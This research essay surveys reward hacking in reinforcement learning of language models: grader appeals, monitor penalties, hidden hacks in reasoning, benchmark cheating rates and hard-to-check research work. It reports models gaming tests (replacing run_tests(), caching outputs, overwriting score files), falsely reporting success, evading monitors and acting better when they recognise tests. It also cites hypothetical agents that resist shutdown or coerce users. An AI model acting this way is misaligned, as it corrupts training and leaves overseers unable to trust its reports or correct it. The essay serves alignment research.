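A proposal from August 2026 would let models appeal against flawed tasks and graders. A model that judges its task impossible could stop and submit easily checked evidence, such as proof that a required file is missing. If the instructions are ambiguous, it could ask the one question that would settle the matter. It could also challenge a faulty grader, such as one that requires a format the instructions never mention. A separate checker would rule on appeals and pass difficult ones to more expensive checkers, with a person as the final judge.

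The model would also state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed. Its score for the appeal would depend only on how accurate that estimate was, for example through the Brier score

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails, and lower scores are better. Suppose an appeal has a 20% chance. A model that claims 90% can expect a Brier score of 0.65, and a model that admits to 20% can expect 0.16, so bluffing doesn't pay. Developers would also force appeals at random moments and include some tasks known to be impossible, to catch models that fail to appeal when they should.

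The scheme is speculative, but some evidence supports its central idea. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, the option to give up greatly reduced hacking on data entry but helped less on programming problems. Appeals also don't stop a model that could do the work but finds a shortcut easier, and they depend on checkers that a model might learn to mislead.

### Graders that improve with the model

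The Qwen Team argues that graders must improve alongside the model, because an improving model eventually finds what any fixed grader misses. As a simple example, the list of shortcuts in its own monitor grew during training.

A more ambitious version would use an adversarial grader that keeps an archive of past hacks, writes new tests aimed at the weak points of each attempt, and combines several checkers with different blind spots. The grader would have an advantage because it could consult the whole archive, while the model would have only what training had left in its weights. Better AI would then help close loopholes as well as find them, whereas people now write many of the patches by hand.

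A grader rewarded for finding faults may start to invent them, for instance by writing tests that depend on an odd reading of the instructions. The grader and the model could also settle into a pattern where the tests look sensible and the model passes them, but both ignore part of the task. Image generators that are trained to fool a detector avoid some of this, because the detector can compare their output with real photographs. Reward hacking often has no such outside standard, so people would still have to audit a random sample.

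The grader may not need to be a stronger model than the one it grades. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a checker built from the same model that produces the work. The checker uses evidence from files and tools to settle disagreements between attempts and to challenge claims on which all the attempts agree. On five sets of office-style tasks and with two models, it chose between attempts better than any other method tested. Revising the work using that evidence raised the average score by more than six points over a single attempt. But the model was not trained to satisfy the checker, so the result doesn't show how long the checker would stay reliable in RL.

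### Whether checking is easier than producing

Improvements to graders can keep up with new loopholes more easily if checking work is easier than producing it. Many people think it is, partly because of problems like sudoku, where checking a solution is much quicker than finding one. But these problems come from a class called NP, which is roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they are a biased sample of tasks.

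A counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

Optimists reply that a grader can accept programs that obviously stop and send back the rest, so it doesn't have to decide every case. Someone who orders a pile of sand at least six inches high can ask for a taller one if they can't tell whether it is high enough. Lean works similarly, because the model has to supply a proof and Lean rejects any step it can't verify.

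Sending unclear work back is less effective if bad work can look clear. To be sure that a program is secure, a checker must rule out every possible hole, while an attacker needs only one. Optimists answer that a specific claim about a hole is usually easy to verify, so one AI can search for holes and people can confirm them. Pessimists object that this confirms individual faults but never shows that none remain. They add that people would rarely notice faults that are hard to recognise even when pointed out, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare.

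The cases support both sides, because faults were often easy to confirm but hard to find. Greenblatt confirmed one by asking Claude Opus 4.5 directly whether it had done the conversion, and the answer was no. But nobody noticed that the Erdős problem had been mistranslated until a trivial proof appeared.

RL makes the pessimists' concern more serious because it puts adversarial pressure on the grader even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. Training discourages the flaws that the grader detects, so the remaining flaws are increasingly ones it misses. Rejecting everything the grader can't verify would help, but on a market report or a large software project that would mean rejecting nearly everything, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

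### Learning the rule behind the patches

Developers would not need to find every loophole if the model could learn the general rule behind their patches. For example, a cleaning robot banned from breaking white vases would have to infer that it shouldn't break any vases. The hope is that enough varied patches would teach a model restrictions nobody had listed, including some that look nothing like the examples.

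One reason for hope is that a learner that favours simple rules should learn "don't break vases" rather than the more complicated "don't break white vases". But sometimes the unwanted rule is simpler. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits all its experience and is simpler than "do what people want". OpenAI and Apollo's experiment with o3 may be an example, since the model increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded over what a person had asked for.

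NVIDIA's tests on software repairs suggested that models often already understand the general rule, and that the harder problem is getting them to keep following it when breaking it earns more reward.

### Several remedies for one loophole

Two sets of experiments, the first from December 2025 and the second from November 2026, compared ways to stop a model from learning the same loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported the second set in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

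Both trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that a function called run_tests() graded. The model could replace this function by writing its own with the same name. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention the loophole. In the 2025 experiments, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its answers before this training. Without any remedy, it discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and afterwards 79% of answers were hacks. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the function.

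The researchers used a monitor to flag attempts, then either applied a penalty that cancelled the reward for passing the tests or removed the flagged attempts from training. With a perfect monitor, which knew the true test results, hacking stayed near 0% under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. The model also became slightly better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

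The imperfect monitors gave mixed results, with three runs for each combination. The model never learned to hack when it was penalized based on a probe, a small classifier that reads its internal activity, but with screening based on the probe, it did in one run. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but a penalty based on its verdicts still prevented hacking, though it somewhat reduced programming ability. With screening by the same judge, the model learned to hack in two runs. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is allowed, gave only modest protection at test time, and its results varied widely.

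Whether a penalty deters hacking depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. In these experiments a properly formatted answer earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned 3 more, and the penalty was 3. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. A hack then earns on average

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

and an honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns

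$$0.5 + 3s - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3s$$

Hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever $s$, the chance that the honest attempt succeeds, is below 0.2. A monitor that works well on moderately difficult tasks can therefore fail on very hard ones, even if it is just as accurate on them.

The 2026 experiments, which were longer and used ten runs for each setting, were less encouraging. In most runs, the model learned to hack despite a penalty based on a probe or a judge, because it learned to produce answers that the monitor misjudged. An important difference is that in 2025 the probe was trained on examples of the same loophole and the judge's instructions described it. In 2026, the probe was trained on other kinds of data and the judge got only a general description of reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from earlier hacked runs, it again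 suppressed the hack. The good results from 2025 are therefore stronger evidence that monitors can patch a known loophole than that they can prevent an unknown one.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to learn.

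Easier problems also helped. All the unmonitored runs learned to hack on the standard problems, of which the untrained model could solve 20%. Only 60% of runs did on an easier set, of which it could solve 49%. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. This fits the simplified model above, in which frequent honest success makes a rare loophole less likely to be learned.

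Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements on two other tasks. In one, the model gave medical advice and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. Combining easier problems with a stronger judge that flagged more answers reduced hacking on the medical task to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and fully suppressed invented details in the biographies. A probe did equally well on the medical task but reduced invented details only slightly. In all their experiments, no method completely removed reward hacking without some loss of performance.

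### A penalty on what the model writes

A patch can also reduce the signs of a loophole without closing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected to any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

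In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop discussing hacking in the other run. A developer who searched that run's reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was becoming more common. Reading the reasoning was still useful, because about two-thirds of the hacks left some trace in it.

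### How much the newest models still hack

Some companies have recently reduced hacking greatly, at least in tests. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published results for agents in 25 scenarios that each offered a shortcut. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each hacked in 4.1% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

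Such a wide range of hacking rates among models released at around the same time suggests that developers' choices matter a lot, and that models can become more capable without hacking more. But the rates depend heavily on the test. On a different set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls these findings very tentative, but had the impression that Fable 5.2 exaggerated its results and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right,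 Anthropic has made much more progress on obvious traps than on the ordinary weaknesses of graders, which matter most in training.

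## Which kind of training is likely to lead to transformative AI

A weak grader does the most harm if a company uses it to train its most capable systems, but outsiders know little about what those systems train on. *The Verification Horizon* reports that software repairs have become a major source of synthetic coding data for language models. The Qwen Team's paper cites the team's own work and reports from Cursor and the makers of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM-5. The team kept its two loosest graders, engineers' reactions and the agent that inspects whole projects, out of RL. If other developers do the same with their loosest graders, models will get less training in exploiting the worst loopholes than the judges' error rates suggest.

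The large American companies disclose less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) concedes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It offers measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, but none of them shows the mixture of tasks used in training. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

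Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to RL and reasoning models. The timing is slight, indirect evidence that checkable tasks drive progress. But most benchmarks are easy to check, so the index would mainly measure progress on checkable work.

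### Work that is easy to check

The best-known argument that AI will improve fastest on checkable work comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, but any visitor can soon tell whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in one sentence but would take years to test.

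Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly emphasizes how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for each.

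Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to four kinds of work. The ratings are rough and are not Wei's.

| Condition | Competition problem with an answer key | Software repair with tests | Market report with a judge | A business run for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree what a good solution is | yes | mostly | no | mostly |
| A check takes seconds | yes | minutes | yes | months or years |
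| Many checks can run at once | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The score closely follows quality | yes | partly | weakly | partly, with much luck |
| The score ranks solutions, beyond pass or fail | no | no | yes | yes |

Three of the conditions (speed, scale and a graded score) concern how smoothly training runs. A task can meet all three and still have a loophole, and fast checking helps a model find it by allowing more attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the loophole, a model has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to find it in 100,000.

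Easy checks also miss more than they seem to. A visitor can see that a website loads but not whether it stores passwords safely. Another of Wei's examples is BrowseComp, a web research test where anyone can quickly look up whether an answer fits the question. An answer copied from the key that Claude Opus 4.6 found online would have passed that check.

Loopholes matter less when the answer itself is the goal. Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes many candidate programs, scores them and improves the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Nobody knew the best answer in advance, so the system could not have copied it, and a valid packing is equally useful however the system found it. With a training problem, the developers already have the answer and want the AI to learn the skill of solving it. An AI therefore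 has much less room for loopholes when it works on one valuable open problem than when it trains on thousands of solved ones.

### How large the checkable tasks have become

Greenblatt moved towards Wei's view in early 2026, after seeing models finish very large software jobs. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research, covers software work that needs no new ideas and that automatic tests can easily check. In one trial, Greenblatt gave agents one or two hours' worth of written guidance for two projects that might take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was of low quality.

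Forecasters often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt put the horizon for this kind of work at between a month and several years on 1 March 2026. That was around 20 times the horizon on METR's standard tasks, and Greenblatt had expected about 4 times.

This is because an agent can write its own tests and keep working until it passes them or its budget runs out. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them, and it can try again. Easy checking therefore lets the company train on such tasks and lets the finished model correct itself on the job. According to Greenblatt, models do best on tasks that they can check themselves, worse on tasks that only the company can check during training, and worst on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The drop from the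 first group to the second seems much larger than the drop from the second to the third. If that is right, exact training rewards explain less of the recent progress than the verifier's law suggests, and self-checking explains more.

Greenblatt raised the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%. Full automation here means that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. Greenblatt expects a weaker milestone around early 2031, when a company would rather lose all its researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median for the same milestone across manufacturing, energy, other research and war is late 2034. This broader milestone comes closest to transformative AI. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects comparable milestones somewhat sooner, in early 2030 and mid-2032.

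Greenblatt also forecast that by the end of 2026, models would have a time horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need little invention. The 1.6-million-line proof about the xv6 operating system is on about that scale, but results on a benchmark from November 2026 are less impressive.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua in Java, then updates it for each new version of the language. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from whatever code the agent left behind, and an attempt counts only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

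These results conflict with the forecast less than they first appear to. The chains average 8.3 steps. If the steps were independent, an agent that passed 82% of them would complete only about 19% of the chains, because

$$0.82^{8.3} \approx 0.19$$

Greenblatt expected the 90% reliability horizon to be only hours or days, far shorter than the 50% horizon. The forecast also assumed that the AI could spend about as much as a human team would cost, whereas the benchmark limits the time for each step. The benchmark's designers also wanted tasks that the newest models would find hard. So the results show that these models are still unreliable on long jobs, but not whether the forecast for the 50% horizon was too high.

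A stronger objection is that some large tasks are long only because they have many parts. Greenblatt observes that a lot of software is "a large number of different things that need to get done". A year of work that splits into 200 separate jobs of a day or two mainly tests whether the agent keeps going. Software with many interacting processes or difficult algorithms is harder to split up this way, and so is research in which each experiment depends on understanding the last. The steps in the Lua task depend on one another, which may be one reason models did worse on it than on Greenblatt's projects.

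If checkable work does lead to transformative AI, graders will mostly be programs, and developers can harden a program against each known attack. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders before releasing the benchmark and found several ways to cheat them. In one task, a background process overwrote the file that held the score. In another, the program stored its outputs and returned them when the same input came up again. This made a piece of encryption code appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times faster for the reference solution. They closed that loophole by changing the input slightly on every timed run. In a third task, the submission hid a compressed copy of the official program and unpacked it while the grader was building the software.

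These attacks show how much room for loopholes remains even when everyone agrees on the result, because the grader has to run code that the agent wrote. The self-checking that Greenblatt describes adds another grader, the agent's own tests. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Work that is hard to check

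Greenblatt himself gives the best argument that checkable work will not be enough. Only a small part of current AI research is cheap to check and needs no new ideas, such as writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools, or tuning prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other machine learning research needs either expensive experiments or good judgment about which idea to try and what a result means. Very strong performance on the checkable part would therefore speed up a company moderately until it hit another bottleneck.

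Greenblatt gave agents a checkable AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. They made progress that would take a strong professional between a few days and slightly more than a week. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. This is only one task, but agents made months of progress on ordinary software, which was also easy to check.

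Greenblatt allows that if AIs became vastly better than people at checkable tasks, large numbers of small experiments might make up for poor judgment. Current models are not at that level.

METR found something similar when it assessed Anthropic. According to a summary on the website Globaia, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR attributes roughly 80% of that speed-up to AI. Most of the benefit comes from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life".

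Anthropic's own estimate seems more dramatic. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Work that Claude "leads" falls just below full autonomy. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%.

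The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but thresholds can exaggerate a trend. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past the threshold. The rating also has the usual weaknesses of a model judge, and this judge assessed work by its own model family. The 26% figure does not show whether Claude leads the checkable parts of the research or the parts that need judgment, and knowing that would decide between the two views.

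Experts disagree on questions of judgment, so a grader has little to compare an answer with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. When the researchers first chose independently, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements, and the paper kept only the strongly held verdicts. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

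Models are improving at a narrower kind of judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a test in which Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Published work by AI research agents has the same shortage of checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. While 83% released their code, only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and the same share reported any method of checking whether a finding was new. Nine could repeat the whole research cycle without help, but only one of them had an outside check built into the cycle, and that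 system was older than language models. Ding and colleagues conclude that AI discoveries are trustworthy where something other than the model's own judgment decides what counts as a discovery, as in formal proof.

If this kind of work decides when transformative AI arrives, there will be much more room for loopholes. Companies could train on it directly, with judges or people as graders, but they would be rewarding research that looks convincing. Greenblatt's agents already oversold their results on tasks like these. People can review only a tiny share of the agents' work. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them reach a person, according to IT之家. Alternatively, companies could train only on checkable tasks and rely on the skills carrying over.

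### Turning hard work into checkable work

Some open-ended tasks can be made checkable. Wei points out that preparation makes checking easier, since someone can write an answer key or a thorough test suite once and reuse it for any number of attempts. Rubrics, formal proofs and step-by-step tests extend this idea to harder work.

The Qwen Team is less hopeful and thinks coding agents are making work easier to produce than to check, the reverse of the usual pattern. It judges a grader by its scalability (whether it can be used at the scale training requires), its faithfulness (how much of the user's intention it captures) and its robustness (whether it still works when a model is trained to score well on it). Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only a small part of what people want. Judges are scalable and capture more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts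 are faithful and robust, but companies can't hire enough of them. The team thinks no existing grader has all three qualities.

Splitting a project into separately rewarded steps can reduce the share of rewarded attempts that are hacks, even if the grader is no better. Suppose that an agent completes a whole chain of steps honestly 18.5% of the time and hacks it 4% of the time (the second figure is invented). If only the whole chain is rewarded, about 18% of rewarded attempts would be hacks. If each step had its own reward, with 82% honest success and the same 4% chance of a hack, the share would fall to about 5%. But more steps also mean more graders to attack, so the gain depends on each grader being as well protected as the one it replaces.

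Preparing tasks of this quality is expensive. Zeng and colleagues report that annotators in the review that produced SWE-bench Verified flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. To avoid these problems, Zeng and colleagues took each step and its tests from the same existing material, such as a published standard, and had experienced engineers review every task twice. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of tasks can't easily do that.

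AI could build the tasks instead, but Greenblatt is unsure whether this work is itself checkable. It's hard to tell whether a training environment is sound, and nobody knows how much harm it would do if a large share were flawed. The Qwen Team's agents wrote test scripts that just searched for words from the correct fix, and the team noticed only because it looked for such scripts. If one model built most of a company's environments, it might repeat the same mistake in many of them, and the same hack would then earn reward in all of those.

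### Making a number out of research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far to make research judgment checkable. It defines research taste as the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark measures the last two. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes the code, runs it and reports the result. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip or 120 hours have passed.

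Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They score a model by its compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(y)}{C_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

where $C(y)$ is the computing time needed to reach score $y$, and $y$ is the final score of whichever did worse, the expert or the model. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

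Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Six months earlier, Greenblatt had thought AIs were at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human researchers. On small tasks, AIs have apparently already outperformed the best of a few experts.

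Reducing a skill to a number leaves some of it out, and TasteVal omits the choice of problem, which may matter most. Its tasks have fast, low-noise scoring and run on a single chip, whereas the most important experiments at AI companies are far larger. A different measure from the same runs, the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. So models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's score, but their progress beyond it has been slower.

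Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI auditor check every submission for reward hacking. For the four newest models, it flagged none of the entries that counted towards the score. About a third of the invalid submissions across all models broke the rule against training on validation data. Jaffe and Sherburn credit careful instructions and environments for the low rate of reward hacking. This is encouraging, but people reviewed only the submissions that the auditor flagged, so they could not catch what it missed. The auditor was also built on Opus 5.5, one of the four newest models.

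TasteVal is a test, not a training environment. If a company trained a model on something like it, the strict separation between the model and the code would prevent the most familiar hacks, since the model could not read the scoring program. The model could still try to persuade the coding agent to break a rule, and the two monitors that read their messages would become part of the grader.

### Whether skills carry over

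Companies would have little need to train on loosely graded work if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to it. In a small TasteVal experiment that bears on this, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and all the scores from four tasks, and told the model only that somebody would evaluate its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

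The models therefore kept about half of their skill without a clean score. The humans in the baseline still had their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. In nearly every run the models built their own evaluation sets to check their work, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at this. It often chose public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

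Other evidence suggests that judgment improves more slowly than checkable skills. Greenblatt thinks that taste comes mostly from pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text) or from RL in the same field, and that it transfers poorly between fields. Greenblatt estimates that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. The roughly 20-fold gap between the easily checked software tasks and METR's standard ones also supports this, as does a further two- to threefold gap between METR's tasks and a random sample of work inside AI companies.

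In TasteVal too, models lacked some habits of good researchers. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. No model invented a new method in the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, but none of the human experts did either, so this is better evidence of what researchers can do in 40 hours than of a limit of AI.

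The forecasts depend heavily on how well these skills carry over. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research speeds itself up. The probability that improving taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast on large, messy research projects as on TasteVal.

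Bad habits learned in training may also carry over to other tasks. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, learning to hack coding tests led to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Restricting RL to checkable tasks would keep loose graders out of training, but a loophole in a test suite could still affect behaviour outside programming.

### Rewards from the real world

In a 2025 book chapter, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of RL, instead predict an "era of experience", in which agents learn mainly from the consequences of their actions over long periods rather than from human text. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date its beginning to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for mathematics, which learned by constantly interacting with a formal proof checker. The checker verifies proofs exactly, whereas the rewards that Silver and Sutton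 propose for later agents are much looser.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests basing rewards on measurable facts about the world, such as profit, exam results, error rates or energy use. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would choose and combine the measurements. If the goal were "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the reward over time, so a little human feedback could steer a lot of learning.

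Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align RL agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from learning of this kind but thinks the proposed reward would be disastrous. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) points out that if a wearable tracker counts the steps in the fitness example, the agent could take it off the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward did require exercise, the agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into expressing it. Byrnes argues that letting feedback choose among many possible rewards doesn't help if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour.

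RL developers already know how to handle small failures of this kind. They train the agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a while. It fails when an agent can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as another obstacle. Byrnes cites the Arbital article on the nearest unblocked strategy as a caricature of this contest between developers and agent. The happiness AI in that article also stops being correctable once it can plan this well.

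A reader suggested that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a model that cheats is not very useful. Byrnes replied that the problem in systems like OpenAI's o3 was minor and that companies could correct it without new ideas. In *Foom & Doom 2*, however, Byrnes expects the failures to return in agents that rely on RL far more than o3 does, because their reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language". That contrast seems too sharp. The medical rubrics were in ordinary English and still rewarded worse answers, and the test suites companies use today are code.

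Rewarding real outcomes has an advantage over using a judge, because an agent can't make money for long with a program that only looks finished. Suppose a company gives an agent $100,000 and rewards it only if the account later holds $1 billion, after a year spent looking for fraud. The long check would catch many tricks that a judge would miss. But its environment would now be the whole economy, so the agent could find an enormous range of strategies, and it would be rewarded for any profitable wrongdoing that the investigators missed.

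The same delay makes such rewards slow to learn from. Running a real business fails at least two of Wei's conditions, because checks take months and few can run at once. Karpathy's version also requires that a task can be reset for another attempt, and nobody can reset a market. Greenblatt thinks that training on tasks as costly as real deployments won't generally be practical, although skills from cheaper tasks may carry over. In the near term, companies are therefore more likely to train a model on millions of cheaper tasks and then on real outcomes than to train it on real outcomes alone. That model would keep whatever it had learned from the cheaper tasks about getting past graders.

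Byrnes expects warning signs before the debugging loop fails, such as an agent that tries to hide dangerous behaviour and gets caught. But developers would then change the reward until the signs disappeared, and might well conclude they had solved the problem.
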